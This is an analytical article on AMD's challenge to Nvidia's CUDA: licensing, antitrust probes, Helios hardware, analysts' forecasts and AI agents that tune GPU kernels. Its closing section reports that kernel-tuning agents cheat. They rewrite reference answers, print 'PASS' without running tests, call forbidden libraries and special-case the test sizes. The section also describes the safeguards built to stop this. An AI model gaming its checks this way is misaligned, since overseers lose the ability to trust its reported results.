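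New model designs tend to reach Nvidia's chips first, because most researchers develop them there. Some designs also suit Nvidia's chips better. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, argues that the Chinese lab DeepSeek shaped its models' sub-networks for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and that they run poorly on Google's TPUs as a result. A sub-network's size determines the size of the matrices a chip has to multiply, and a size that fills one chip's matrix circuits can leave part of another's idle. Patel concludes that the "CUDA moat" was never really about CUDA, since the largest gains come from designing model, kernels and chip together. If he is right, even a perfect translation of CUDA code would leave AMD with models that fit Nvidia's hardware better. This should hurt AMD less than Google, because AMD's MI455X resembles Hopper in several ways.

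### The licence and the competition authorities

CUDA's licence forbids one way of avoiding this work. Nvidia's *EULA* (2026), the version for CUDA 13.3, bars users from decompiling the output of Nvidia's tools "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". Tom's Hardware found this clause in the licence installed with CUDA 11.6 and later versions, but not with 11.4 or 11.5. It thought the likely targets were ZLUDA and Chinese GPU makers.

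On a plain reading, the clause does not prevent a company from translating source code that it wrote itself. The licence leaves developers the rights to their own applications, and translating CUDA C++ source into HIP involves no decompiling, whether a person or an AI agent does it. An agent that decompiled CUDA binaries to rewrite them for AMD would violate the clause.

Another, broader clause allows developers to use the toolkit to build applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". Lawyers could argue about what this means for a team that uses Nvidia's files or tools while preparing an AMD version. Nvidia can also end the licence of anyone who takes part in legal proceedings against it over the toolkit, which gives companies that depend on CUDA a reason to avoid a dispute.

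France's competition authority has named dependence on CUDA as a concern. In a 2024 text that PC Gamer quotes, the authority called CUDA the only software "100% compatible" with the GPUs needed for accelerated computing. It had carried out an unannounced inspection in the graphics-card sector in September 2023. Its general rapporteur, Umberto Berkani, said on 9 July 2026 that its investigation of Nvidia was nearing its end, according to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*.

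The investigators must decide whether to issue a statement of objections, a formal accusation that Nvidia could contest. Such cases often take another year or more after that, according to The Next Web's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*. The maximum fine is 10 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The authority can also order a company to change its behaviour or accept binding promises from it. A promise to drop the translation clause would help someone trying to leave CUDA more than a fine would, but it would not supply the missing libraries.

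The US Justice Department is reviewing Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, says the department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, says the department has also been investigating Nvidia's broader business practices for years. The deal matters to AMD because its main competitor would own the site that distributes the more than three million models AMD advertises as running on its platforms without changes.

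AMD's progress could ease regulatory pressure on Nvidia. O'Donnell said on the July panel that regulators need to worry less about breaking up a company if a real competitor is emerging.

### How Nvidia has changed CUDA

Nvidia has been making CUDA easier to program while AMD catches up. CUDA 13.1, released in December 2025, introduced CUDA Tile, a style of programming in which the programmer describes operations on whole blocks of numbers and the software manages the threads. Triton works in a similar way, but CUDA Tile code runs only on Nvidia's chips.

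Nvidia initially released two components, a Python-based language called cuTile and a new intermediate instruction set called Tile IR. Nvidia says tile code will work on future GPU generations. If the code stays fast as well as correct, programmers will no longer have to rewrite their fastest kernels for each new generation. Tom's Hardware explains that makers of other programming tools that now produce PTX can add a second path that produces Tile IR. A portable language could then have a faster path on Nvidia hardware that has no equivalent on AMD's.

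Nvidia has extended the tile system quickly but unevenly. Nvidia's *CUDA 13.2 Introduces Enhanced CUDA Tile Support and New Python Features* lists support for the Ampere, Ada and Blackwell generations, with Hopper to follow in a later release. CUDA 13.3, whose licence dates from May 2026, let programmers write tile kernels in C++ and examine them in Nsight Compute. It also added CompileIQ, a tool that tries many compiler settings, keeps the best and combines them into new candidates. Nvidia reports gains of up to 15 percent on matrix multiplication and attention kernels. That matches the lead in peak compute that AMD claims for Helios, but most kernels will gain less than the maximum.

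A later update added support for compiling code for Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which compete with the MI455X. It also gave development tools and AI agents fuller descriptions of Nvidia's Python functions, which helps agents call them correctly. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* shows that the newest version is already two releases past the one that added Ampere GPUs, which predate Hopper, to the tile system.

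Nvidia's programmers also use AI agents. Ankit Patel, who runs Nvidia's developer ecosystem, told Business Insider that the company uses them to develop CUDA faster and test it on a larger scale, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. Huang said in April that Nvidia used "a ton of AI" to create its kernels. People who expect AI to erase CUDA's lead often compare AMD's future software with Nvidia's present software. Agents will close the gap only if they help AMD more than they help Nvidia, which could happen because copying a known result is usually easier than finding a new one.

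Nvidia is fairly open with the software that its customers already share with users of other chips. It contributes code to Triton, publishes the source of NCCL and CUTLASS, and accepted AMD's additions to NIXL. The core of the CUDA toolkit, including the main compiler and math libraries, remains proprietary, and the licence bars users from doing anything that would place the toolkit under an open-source licence. Nvidia gives up little by being open with the shared tools, because those that run best on its GPUs help to sell them, and AMD still has to write its own version of all the software beneath those tools.

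### The labs that write their own kernels

A few very large customers may not need most of this. Dwarkesh Patel told Huang in April that five big cloud companies supply about 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue and can afford to write their own kernels. OpenAI built Triton, and Anthropic and Google run mostly on chips other than Nvidia's. Labs like these have little use for lithography libraries or certified medical applications, and they employ people who can find bugs in a driver.

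Huang replied that these labs still need Nvidia's engineers to get the most out of its chips. He also said that the cloud companies rent most of their Nvidia GPUs to outside customers, who want the hardware that the most software supports. Amazon's experience supports his second point. Business Insider has reported that internal Amazon documents describe CUDA as a major obstacle to adoption of its own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia. Amazon has plenty of money and engineers, and a cloud in which to offer the chips, but its customers had already written their code for Nvidia.

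Dwarkesh Patel objected that the outside customers are largely OpenAI, Anthropic and other big labs. Huang rejected this and pointed to tens of thousands of AI companies. Neither gave a breakdown of spending, and the number of companies doesn't show where most of it comes from, because one frontier lab can spend more on computing than thousands of start-ups combined.

Huang also called Anthropic's heavy use of TPUs and Trainium "a unique instance, not a trend", and said OpenAI still used overwhelmingly Nvidia hardware. His claim no longer describes large buyers well, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have since brought AMD's Helios racks online. CUDA did not stop these companies from adding AMD hardware, but all five still buy from Nvidia, so the purchases don't show that they are ready to leave it.

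Some of Nvidia's competitors think the shift from training to inference will spread this freedom to smaller buyers. Marshall Choy of Rebellions, a South Korean AI-chip company, told Business Insider that CUDA is no longer decisive in inference, where companies care more about running models profitably than about getting the highest performance. Chris Lattner of Modular, a software company owned by the chipmaker Qualcomm, described CUDA's age as a burden as well as a strength, because Nvidia designed it before the AI boom and has kept adding layers since. Nvidia says inference and AI agents make tuning across the whole system more important. All three companies have a commercial interest in the question, but Choy's point fits companies that serve open models through vLLM. A bank or hospital with hundreds of older applications may still depend heavily on CUDA's libraries, even if its AI models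 would run well on AMD's chips.

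## The view that AMD can be a strong second supplier if it executes

AMD could sell many GPUs without ending CUDA's lead. Companies that spend billions of dollars on one component usually want two suppliers, so that a shortage or price rise at one doesn't hold them up. Days before the July event, theCUBE Research's *AMD’s Next Reinvention, A New Playbook for the AI Era* described AMD as the "indispensable second platform" in a market that Nvidia would probably keep dominating. Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis likewise expect the market to grow so fast that AMD can gain share while Nvidia's revenue keeps rising steeply.

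A second supplier's software can be less complete than a main supplier's. A cloud company that keeps Nvidia for most of its work can choose two or three popular models, tune them for AMD's chips and send part of its traffic to those chips. It doesn't have to replace Nvidia libraries such as cuLitho or retrain its whole staff. If the same company made AMD its main supplier, ROCm would have to run nearly everything it does, including anything new its researchers develop.

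### What the customers' orders prove

After the event, TBR concluded that Helios made AMD a credible second source for whole racks, and it expected AMD to take share from Nvidia through 2030. It did not think AMD had shown that customers would use its chips as a primary platform for a broad range of work. TBR also thinks the role of second source is changing. Some customers who used to buy AMD's GPUs because Nvidia's were scarce now plan complete AMD racks in advance and work with AMD on tuning early, which should leave fewer software problems to discover after delivery.

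TBR's main evidence is AMD's list of customers, though it notes that they were at different stages in July, from Meta's tests to OpenAI and Anthropic's commitments with set dates.

Some of these orders are weak evidence about ROCm. AMD has given OpenAI and Meta rights to AMD shares. Shan and colleagues value these rights at close to 105 percent of the price of the hardware if both companies buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600. Customers with such terms can tolerate many software problems. In addition, most of Meta's order is for a cut-down MI455X with half the computing silicon and half the memory stacks. Meta's infrastructure teams chose it for recommendation systems, which rank posts and advertisements. Meta's newer AI group, TBD Lab, reportedly has no interest in using it for language models.

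Microsoft's order is more persuasive. According to the same article, Microsoft dropped AMD after the MI300X because of unreliable memory chips and poor software, skipped the next two generations, and has now returned for the MI455X. But Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to be the main user of Microsoft's racks, so the order may partly reflect what OpenAI wanted.

By about late 2027, TBR wants to see AMD deliver Helios on schedule, win follow-on orders and provide consistent performance and support on racks from different manufacturers. That consistency depends partly on software. HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and others can each choose their own cooling, power and management systems, and they also distribute the firmware, so a setup that works on one company's Helios may need changes on another's. TBR also treats AMD's claim of up to 30 percent more tokens per dollar as provisional, because AMD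 calculated it from estimated speeds and prices for a single model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

Zeus Kerravala, who called openness "necessary but not sufficient", would wait longer. He wrote in SiliconANGLE that most large AI organisations still treat AMD as "the second platform to be qualified", and that changing this will take several product cycles of flawless execution. AMD plans one new rack a year, with Helios 500 in 2027 and Helios 600 in 2028, so it can hardly meet his standard before 2028. Until then, he wants public benchmarks, customer case studies and the specifications of cloud services that rent out Helios.

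### Which buyers the analysts have in mind

IDC judged that AMD's success would depend less on hardware specifications than on momentum among software makers: certified applications, optimised applications, framework support and links to robotics software. Its view differs from TBR's mostly because the two firms are looking at different buyers. IDC's assessment came from analysts who cover workstations and personal computers, and it concentrated on AMD's plan to let developers build AI on a desktop and deploy it in a data center. Certification matters a great deal to a company that depends on commercial design software, but not to Anthropic, which writes its own. AMD could therefore meet all of TBR's criteria with half a dozen giant customers without meeting IDC's.

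The giant customers also do some of AMD's software work. Morgan, co-founder of the trade publication The Next Platform, calls AMD fully competitive in hardware. On software, Morgan's *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money* (2026) says AMD is "getting it done" with help from cloud companies that want an alternative to Nvidia, both to keep pressure on it and to reduce supply risks. Their motive should last as long as Nvidia dominates the market. But they will naturally fix the parts of ROCm that their own models use, and some are also paying engineers to write software for chips they design themselves.

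Analysts disagree more directly about the connections among the 72 GPUs in a rack. Nvidia uses its proprietary NVLink and its own switches, while AMD uses UALink, an open standard, carried over Ethernet. TechInsights' *AMD Helios, RTX Spark, Huawei AI Glasses, Silicon Carbide, Automotive Compute* (2026) describes this as a bigger contest than the one over the chips' performance claims, and TBR thinks the open design will attract suppliers that compete with Nvidia. Shan and colleagues are less impressed, because only Broadcom currently sells a switch chip of the required speed. AMD therefore has one supplier for now, though the open standard allows several. If traffic between GPUs slows down, AMD and Broadcom have to work out together whether the GPU, the switch or the communication library is at fault, while Nvidia can do this within one company.

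Most of these verdicts come from firms with a commercial interest in the industry they assess. TBR and IDC sell research and advice to technology companies, and AMD's website carries a favourable IDC report on AMD's 2025 event. theCUBE Research belongs to the same group as theCUBE, the video channel that AMD paid to cover the July event, and Kerravala's article appeared on that group's news site. These sources' reservations about AMD therefore deserve more weight than their praise.

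### How SemiAnalysis changed its mind

SemiAnalysis has changed its view more than any of these firms, and it has more first-hand experience of ROCm. In December 2024, after five months of trying to run benchmarks on AMD's GPUs, it gave AMD a 0 percent chance of closing the gap with Nvidia in AI chips. The software was broken and improving slowly, and dozens of AMD engineers were working through SemiAnalysis's bug reports.

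Lisa Su asked for a call within hours of SemiAnalysis publishing its criticism of AMD, and the firm's engineers took her through their findings at seven the next morning. SemiAnalysis recounted this in an April 2025 article that raised its estimate of AMD's chances from zero to meaningful. The firm thought the biggest change in four months was in how AMD's management behaved. Su had taken the criticism seriously and adopted many of the recommendations, and AMD had begun to treat software as urgent. SemiAnalysis still thought good software was a long way off. George Hotz, a programmer known for his public complaints about AMD's software, similarly thought in 2025 that AMD's leaders could act quickly but had only recently seen any value in spending on software.

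In January 2026, AMD moved its stable vLLM support into the project's main version. In March, SemiAnalysis reported that fixes by AMD and others had, in less than 30 days, made one large model, Kimi K2.5, respond up to 18 times faster on AMD's chips. It said anyone could get those fixes in the standard vLLM release. A gain that large also shows how badly the model had run at first. By July, AMD had also become much quicker at supporting new models, even in setups that spread the work over several servers, where it had once lagged Nvidia by many months. Because of this progress, and because AI agents were making AMD's smaller engineering staff less of a handicap, Shan and colleagues gave AMD "a great chance of success", provided it solved two problems.

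The change is smaller than "zero" and "great" suggest, because the two ratings measure different things. In 2024 the firm considered whether AMD would close the gap with Nvidia. In 2026 it considered whether AMD would do well and take market share, which is the goal of a second supplier. It gave no date or percentage for checking the forecast. Its daily experience was also with AMD's older chips, and good results there may not carry over to the MI455X, which has a new instruction set.

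SemiAnalysis has several interests of its own. It sells research subscriptions and market models, and it runs InferenceX, a public benchmark of inference speed that one of AMD's tuning tools uses to set its targets. The firm also fixes bugs that affect AMD's chips, and it put AMD in touch with the Nvidia engineers who maintain NIXL. Its April 2025 article carried a notice that AMD was hiring. When it praises AMD for following its recommendations, it is partly judging its own advice. But it has also repeatedly published criticism that AMD's executives disputed, including a forecast that Helios would be late.

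### Cables and retimers

The first problem is that Helios is hard to manufacture. Each rack contains 18 trays of four GPUs, 72 in all, and six trays of switches. Each GPU sends data to the switches over 72 lanes, each carrying 200 gigabits a second, so the rack has 72 × 72 = 5,184 lanes. Each lane needs one pair of copper wires for sending and another for receiving, which makes 10,368 pairs. They run through the backplane, the bank of connectors and cables that joins the trays at the back of the rack.

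More cables, called flyover cables, carry the signals from the backplane over the circuit board to the switch chips, with 1,728 pairs in each switch tray. They preserve a fast signal better than copper lines printed on the board, but workers have to fit them into a crowded tray, and any one of them can fail. Each GPU tray has up to 12 more, squeezed in beside the cooling tubes and power lines. Nvidia had similar trouble with the racks for its GB200 and GB300 chips and changed to trays without these cables for Vera Rubin. Shan and colleagues say AMD learned of Nvidia's new design too late to do the same for Helios.

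AMD also needs retimers, which are chips that clean up a weakened signal and send it on. Nvidia's backplane works without them. In Helios, the circuits that drive the lanes have trouble sending a clean signal all the way to the switch, so up to 85 percent of the lanes, about 4,400, need a retimer. Shan and colleagues put the total at more than 550 Broadcom retimers a rack. These cost money and use power, and technicians have to tune them when they start up the rack. According to the article, the cause may be that AMD made the circuits flexible enough to handle several kinds of connection, or that it designed them less well than Nvidia did.

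In July, Shan and colleagues reported that production was slow and the backplane was unreliable. To a buyer, an unreliable backplane can look like a software fault. If one lane keeps dropping data, a job may hang or slow down, and an engineer may spend days searching the communication library for a bug before checking the cable. But Nvidia got its cabled racks into mass production, so AMD's difficulties are more likely to delay the product and raise its cost than to make the design unworkable.

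AMD and SemiAnalysis had disagreed about the Helios schedule since the winter. In February, The Next Platform (2026) quoted SemiAnalysis as predicting only samples and low-volume production in the second half of 2026. SemiAnalysis did not expect mass production or the first "production tokens", meaning output for real users, until the second quarter of 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD's Anush Elangovan replied that the assessment was wrong and that Helios was on target for the second half of 2026.

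AMD's account of its third quarter supports Elangovan's view. Kovar reported that AMD had shipped in volume and that five customers had working racks, both within the period Elangovan had promised, though Su did not say how much of the work on those racks served real users. A Korean news report, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026), cited Reuters as saying that Meta was still testing early systems.

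According to the report, AMD also forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, 27 percent more than in the third quarter, and higher output of Helios. A company whose rack production had stalled would be unlikely to forecast that, although the total also includes AMD's fast-selling server processors. SemiAnalysis was probably too pessimistic about when the first racks would work. Whether it was also wrong about mass production depends on how many racks AMD ships by the spring. No independent reporting since July appears to address whether AMD has fixed the backplane.

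### GPUs for AMD's own engineers

The other problem is that AMD's engineers don't have enough GPUs. Shan and colleagues call this the engineers' main complaint. AMD relies heavily on temporary clusters, often moves teams between cloud providers, and has less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia reserves for its own developers. Shortly before the July event, management took machines away from the vLLM team, which set back its automated tests.

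AI coding agents make the shortage worse. An engineer who once needed a couple of servers to test her own work may now direct dozens of agents, each of which has to run its code on a GPU to test it. If the agents have to wait for hardware, AMD loses much of the speed they were supposed to provide.

This point was central to Dave Vellante's assessment of the event for theCUBE Research. In SiliconANGLE's *AMD calls its shot, but the real race is engineering velocity* (2026), he argued that the company that could test and improve its whole platform fastest would win, and that AMD lacked testing capacity more than talent. He took the evidence from SemiAnalysis, so his agreement isn't independent confirmation.

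This problem should be easier to solve than the backplane, because AMD makes the GPUs and can keep more of them. But doing so means losing sales, and AMD is most tempted to sell the MI455X, the chip that most needs new software. A slow production ramp would make the shortage worse, because customers and AMD's own engineers would compete for the same few racks.

AMD was due to add 2,000 MI355X GPUs in July and another 6,000 older GPUs later in the year, which Shan and colleagues thought would still be too few. AMD has since kept to its six-week schedule for ROCm releases despite the shortage. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because releases can be on time without being tested enough.

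### The facts in dispute

People who expect open software to loosen CUDA's hold, people who expect CUDA's lead to last and people who see AMD as a strong second supplier agree on a good deal. All of them accept that ROCm has improved and that Nvidia's software is still more complete. They differ on questions that evidence can settle, at least in part:

- Do AI agents help AMD catch up faster than they help Nvidia move ahead? Boppana's prediction that AI will remove the remaining barriers depends on a yes. So, to a lesser degree, does SemiAnalysis's optimism.
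- Does ROCm stay fast and accurate when one large model runs across many GPUs? AMD has made most of its progress on single servers, while the largest operators have moved on to bigger systems.
- Can a buyer without OpenAI's engineers get good results from the MI455X with the standard public software? If not, AMD may remain a supplier to a handful of very large customers.
- Can a laboratory train a frontier model on AMD's chips without losing weeks to faults? A second supplier can live on inference alone, but a primary one can't.
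- How much do buyers spend on work that needs CUDA's specialised libraries or certified applications? Huang's argument is strong if the share is large. If a few laboratories that write their own kernels account for most of the spending, it is much weaker.
- Do AMD's lower cost per token and larger memory pay for the extra engineering? Even an analyst who expects CUDA to stay ahead for years could recommend Helios to a buyer for whom they do.

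## Can AI agents replace years of hand-written GPU code?

AMD's main answer to CUDA's head start is ROCm.AI, a set of tools it showed in July and released with ROCm 10 in August. ITPro's *AMD expands its software stack with Rocm.ai* reports that Vamsi Boppana described the aim as turning popular coding agents into "Rocm superusers". A developer describes a workload and how fast it should run, and the agent works out how to reach that speed.

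ROCm.AI has three parts. AMD Skills are instructions and tested procedures that agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex can load. One guides an agent through setting up a vLLM server on AMD's data-center GPUs, and another helps it diagnose a faulty installation. ROCm CLI, which AMD still labels a preview, is a command-line tool for the same kind of work. Its `rocm serve` command starts a model, and `rocm examine` looks for driver problems. The third part, Hyperloom, rewrites the GPU code itself, so it matters most to the argument about CUDA.

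### How Hyperloom works

A user gives Hyperloom a model, a serving engine and the conditions to tune for, such as the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous users. AMD's *Hyperloom* describes a cycle that then runs without human help:

1. Hyperloom runs the workload and records how long each kernel takes.
2. An analysis agent finds the slowest parts and estimates how close each comes to the chip's limits.
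3. Two agent systems look for improvements in parallel. GEAK rewrites slow kernels in Triton, HIP or AMD's own language FlyDSL. Arbor searches more widely, including the engine's settings and the way it schedules requests.
4. Hyperloom checks that the changed code still gives correct results.
5. It runs the whole workload again and keeps the change only if total throughput has risen.

The cycle then repeats, because speeding up one kernel makes another the bottleneck. At the end, the user gets a report and the proposed code changes. AMD says the system does work in hours that used to take specialists weeks.

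GEAK is the older of the two agent systems. *GEAK* (2025), AMD's first paper on it, covered only Triton kernels on the MI300X and the older MI250. The version AMD released at the July event can tune a whole serving workload. It chooses where to start by multiplying each kernel's share of GPU time by its expected speed-up, according to AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026).

The share of time matters because a faster kernel helps less than it seems to. Suppose a server takes 100 milliseconds to produce a batch of tokens, and one kernel accounts for 40 of them. If GEAK makes that kernel twice as fast, it takes 20 milliseconds. The other 60 don't change, so the total falls to 80, and the server is 100/80 = 1.25 times as fast. Even if the kernel took no time at all, the server could become only 1.67 times as fast. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. For a kernel that takes a share p of the time and becomes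 s times faster, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Speeding up a kernel fivefold adds 1.6 percent to throughput if that kernel takes 2 percent of the running time, while a 15 percent speedup adds 8.5 percent if the kernel takes 60 percent of the time.

A faster kernel can help a real server less than the formula predicts, or even slow it down. *Arbor* (Prakriya, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that took 13.5 percent of the time and became 1.26 times as fast. Throughput should have risen by 2.9 percent but rose by only 1.5 percent, because the server's scheduler responded to the faster kernel by processing fewer requests at once, which made the other steps less efficient. In another case, an agent made a kernel twice as fast but cut the server's throughput by 38 percent, because the new kernel produced a narrower table of results and the next kernel had been tuned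 for a wide one. Testing the kernel alone would not have revealed this, so Hyperloom reruns the whole workload.

### AMD's results

During the keynote, AMD showed an agent tuning the MiniMax M3 model on MI355X GPUs with vLLM. The agent wrote a new kernel for multiplying the matrices in the model's sub-networks, and output rose 38 percent, SiliconANGLE reported. By Amdahl's law, the old kernel must have taken more than a quarter of the running time.

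Shan and colleagues found more modest gains in the notes that GEAK keeps on its own runs. On the MI355X, a rewritten kernel for a model's dense layers, which every token passes through, raised throughput by 21.8 percent. Kernels for mixture-of-experts sub-networks stopped improving at about 1.1 times their original speed. The agent replaced a kernel of this second kind in the stage demonstration, but a 1.1-times speedup can't raise total output by more than 10 percent. The original kernel was therefore probably a poor fit for the MI355X, at least at the sizes AMD used.

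vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes later changes that also sped up MiniMax M3, making it between 1.08 and 1.46 times as fast on the MI355X. One was a new order of work in the sub-network kernels. New models often launch with general-purpose kernels that few people have tuned for AMD, so an agent can quickly find large gains in them.

AMD's tests of GEAK v4 show a similar pattern. Each row below is for one prompt length and 64 simultaneous requests:

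| Model | GPU and engine | What GEAK changed | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | MI300X, SGLang | Matrix kernel, from Triton to FlyDSL | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | MI300X, SGLang | Matrix kernel, from Triton to Composable Kernel | 60% |
| MiniMax M3 | MI355X, vLLM | Sparse-attention kernels, rewritten in Triton | 42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | MI300, SGLang | Sub-network kernel, rewritten in Triton | 25% |
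| DeepSeek V4 Pro | MI355, vLLM | Attention kernel, rewritten in TileLang or moved to Triton | 47% or 108% |

In the two Qwen tests, GEAK gained speed by replacing portable Triton code with code written using AMD's own tools. An operator who accepts such a change gets a faster server but becomes a little more locked in to AMD.

The MiniMax M3 model scores earlier text in blocks of 128 tokens and then reads only the most relevant blocks. The original Triton kernel handled each block as one tile, which was a poor fit for AMD's matrix circuits and fast memory. The agent, GEAK, divided each block into smaller tiles and combined their results, so the answer stayed the same apart from rounding. In one decode step, the original code also used the matrix circuits to multiply a matrix by a single column. Those circuits are built for wider tiles, so most of their work was wasted. GEAK replaced this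 step with ordinary multiplication and addition. Output rose from 1,184 to 1,683 tokens a second, and the median wait for the first token fell from 1.9 seconds to 0.9.

Both are well-known kinds of tuning, but the agent can apply them to model after model without waiting for one of the few people who know how. Boppana said AMD had put 14,000 models through Hyperloom and that this had produced optimizations even a large team could not have managed. The figure shows how widely AMD has used the tool, but it doesn't measure how well the tool worked. It could include thousands of near-identical models that gained a few percent each.

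### The 3.3x and 2.4x claims

When AMD released ROCm 10, it said that a system with ROCm.AI averaged 3.3 times the inference speed and 2.4 times the training speed of one with ROCm 7 on the same hardware. The footnotes to AMD's announcement make these figures much less impressive.

AMD ran the tests on 7 July, seven weeks before ROCm 10 came out, using a preview based on ROCm 7.2.2. It had already published the same averages in its July announcement. They therefore include nothing that AMD added in ROCm 10 itself. The inference figure averages three models on one server with eight MI355X GPUs, and AMD changed the serving engine or its version for each:

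| Model | Older software | Newer software |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | SGLang 0.5.8 | ATOM 0.1.2, AMD's own engine |
| Kimi K2.5 | vLLM 0.16.0 | vLLM 0.22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SGLang 0.5.2, judging by the name of the software package | SGLang 0.5.13 |

AMD credits the gains to "AI-driven optimization", but the comparison also includes everything human programmers added to vLLM and SGLang between those versions. The older DeepSeek package dates from September 2025, so an operator who updates regularly already has much of the improvement. One extreme result could also have raised the average, since gains of 1.5, 1.9 and 6.5 times would average 3.3.

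The training figure is harder to interpret. AMD trained three fairly small mixture-of-experts models, again on a single server. AMD lists the newer software in detail but identifies the baseline only as ROCm 7.0, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Neither figure is evidence about the MI455X or about how AMD compares with Nvidia.

### Code that experts had already tuned

CUDA's lead consists largely of code that experts have tuned for years, so gains on neglected kernels are an incomplete test. Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernelArena*, come closer to a fair one. The team, which works at AMD, gave six combinations of agent and model the same kernels to speed up on an MI300X. Each agent had an hour per task and was told to try up to three versions. The table gives the speed-up for two of the six:

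| Kernels | Tasks | Claude Code: average (median) | GEAK v3: average (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIP kernels for common AI operations | 20 | 6.08x (3.05x) | 9.04x (3.03x) |
| Triton kernels, half of them from vLLM | 20 | 1.95x (1.04x) | 2.75x (1.31x) |
| Kernels in AMD's rocPRIM library | 4 | 1.15x (1.11x) | 1.20x (1.17x) |

The agents produced correct results in 259 of 260 attempts, but their gains depended heavily on how good the original code was. The HIP kernels were simple and left plenty of room for improvement. On the Triton kernels, a few large successes pulled up the average, but Claude Code's typical gain was 4 percent. AMD's engineers had already heavily tuned rocPRIM, a production library for operations such as sorting and searching. The best agents made it 15 to 20 percent faster on average, a good result for an hour's work, but they were building on the engineers' work.

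Other researchers got less encouraging results on production kernels. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) took its tasks from real inference traffic on more than 10,000 chips. Some were Nvidia H20s and the rest were an unnamed chip, possibly AMD's, since part of the traffic used AMD's AITER kernel library. The best of six agents reached 10.7 percent of the estimated hardware limit, and none matched the kernels already in use. The paper attributes most of the gap to the agents' lack of hardware knowledge, such as which instruction to choose, rather than to weak programming.

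Agents appear to do much better with more time and human supervision. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents beat the baseline kernels of FlashInfer, a widely used inference library for Nvidia GPUs. No human wrote or edited any kernel code, but people redirected the agents when they got stuck. *FastKernels* (2026) notes that teams in a related contest had 13 weeks to produce five kernels.

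Software can provide some of that supervision. Prakriya and colleagues gave the same agent 12 hours to speed up DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on four MI355X GPUs. When the agent chose its own targets, it tended to abandon difficult kernels for easier work, and its four runs gained between 6.6 and 19.1 percent, with an average of 14 percent. When a fixed program chose them based on what had worked so far, the average gain was 30.1 percent, and the four runs finished within about a percentage point of each other. The agents in this test and in Claude Code's column above used Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

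Much smaller models do far worse. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on tens of thousands of tested AMD kernels, so that companies could generate kernels on their own machines without sending code to an AI lab. Its first attempt at turning a PyTorch operation into a HIP kernel was correct 34 percent of the time. It solved 33 percent of one set of Triton tasks and 42 percent of another within its allotted attempts. These were the highest scores of the models the team compared under the same limits. A company that can't let a frontier model see its code will therefore still need its own kernel programmers.

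### From CUDA to AMD

Most of these tests start from PyTorch or from code that already runs on AMD, so they don't test moving CUDA code. Liu and colleagues avoided translating CUDA when building their collection because HIPIFY's output may run slowly on AMD's chips or fail to compile. Instead, they had agents write HIP kernels from PyTorch, compile them for AMD and compare the output with PyTorch's.

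Agents need a reference to check their code against. If an operation exists in PyTorch, an agent can generate as many test inputs as it needs and use PyTorch's output as the right answer for each. A company with a 12-year-old CUDA simulation may have few tests and nobody who remembers why the code treats certain inputs differently. An agent could translate the simulation overnight, but someone would still have to decide whether to trust the results.

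On paper, AMD's MI355X has slightly more arithmetic speed than Nvidia's B200 in common AI formats, the same memory bandwidth and 60 percent more memory. Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues argue in *HipKittens* that this performance is "locked away" without mature software. They found that AMD lacked a simple way to write many kinds of fast kernel. Languages such as Triton are easy to use but give up speed, while raw assembly is fast but very hard to write. This trade-off matters less when an agent writes the code, but engineers may find the resulting assembly very hard to maintain.

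Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, gave the best-known account of an AI agent porting software. According to Shan and colleagues, he said he had used Claude over a weekend to get Anthropic's inference software running on AMD hardware. Anthropic had just agreed to buy AMD's chips, so it had a practical reason to try.

The story shows that getting a frontier lab's private software to start on a new vendor's chip, which used to take a team, is now much less work. But the account includes no speeds or error rates, so it doesn't show that the software can run fast and reliably for millions of users. Anthropic was also unusually well prepared. It makes the agent, and its engineers had long since had to separate their software from CUDA because its models already ran on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A bank would be less well prepared in both respects.

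### How agents cheat

Agents that tune GPU kernels are scored on whether their kernels pass tests and how fast they run. Agents do change the tests, which is often easier than writing a faster kernel. Shan and colleagues conclude that it is now harder to trust a kernel's measured speed than to produce the kernel. They found that much of the engineering in AMD's tools exists to stop cheating.

Agents can rewrite the reference answer so that their own output matches it. GEAK has a mode that discards any changes an agent makes to the test files, and Arbor keeps the tests read-only and verifies after each round that they haven't changed. Agents can also skip the test and print "PASS". Apex, an AMD tool that turns agents' work into training data, checks for this. It also has a list of forbidden libraries, because an agent asked to write a Triton kernel may call a finished one from hipBLASLt instead.

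A subtler trick is to write a kernel that works only for the sizes in the test. *AgentKernelArena* tests several sizes and keeps the scoring outside the agent's control. Liu and colleagues added test cases and discarded Triton kernels that passed only for particular inputs or shapes. *D2K-Bench* (2026) lists two newer benchmarks, Robust-kbench and KernelBench-Verified, that strengthen verification and hidden testing. GEAK v4 removes the project's history from the agent's workspace, and a second agent applies each change to a clean copy and measures it again.

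Some errors came from the tools themselves. An earlier version of GEAK sometimes measured the original kernel instead of the agent's new one without reporting the mistake.

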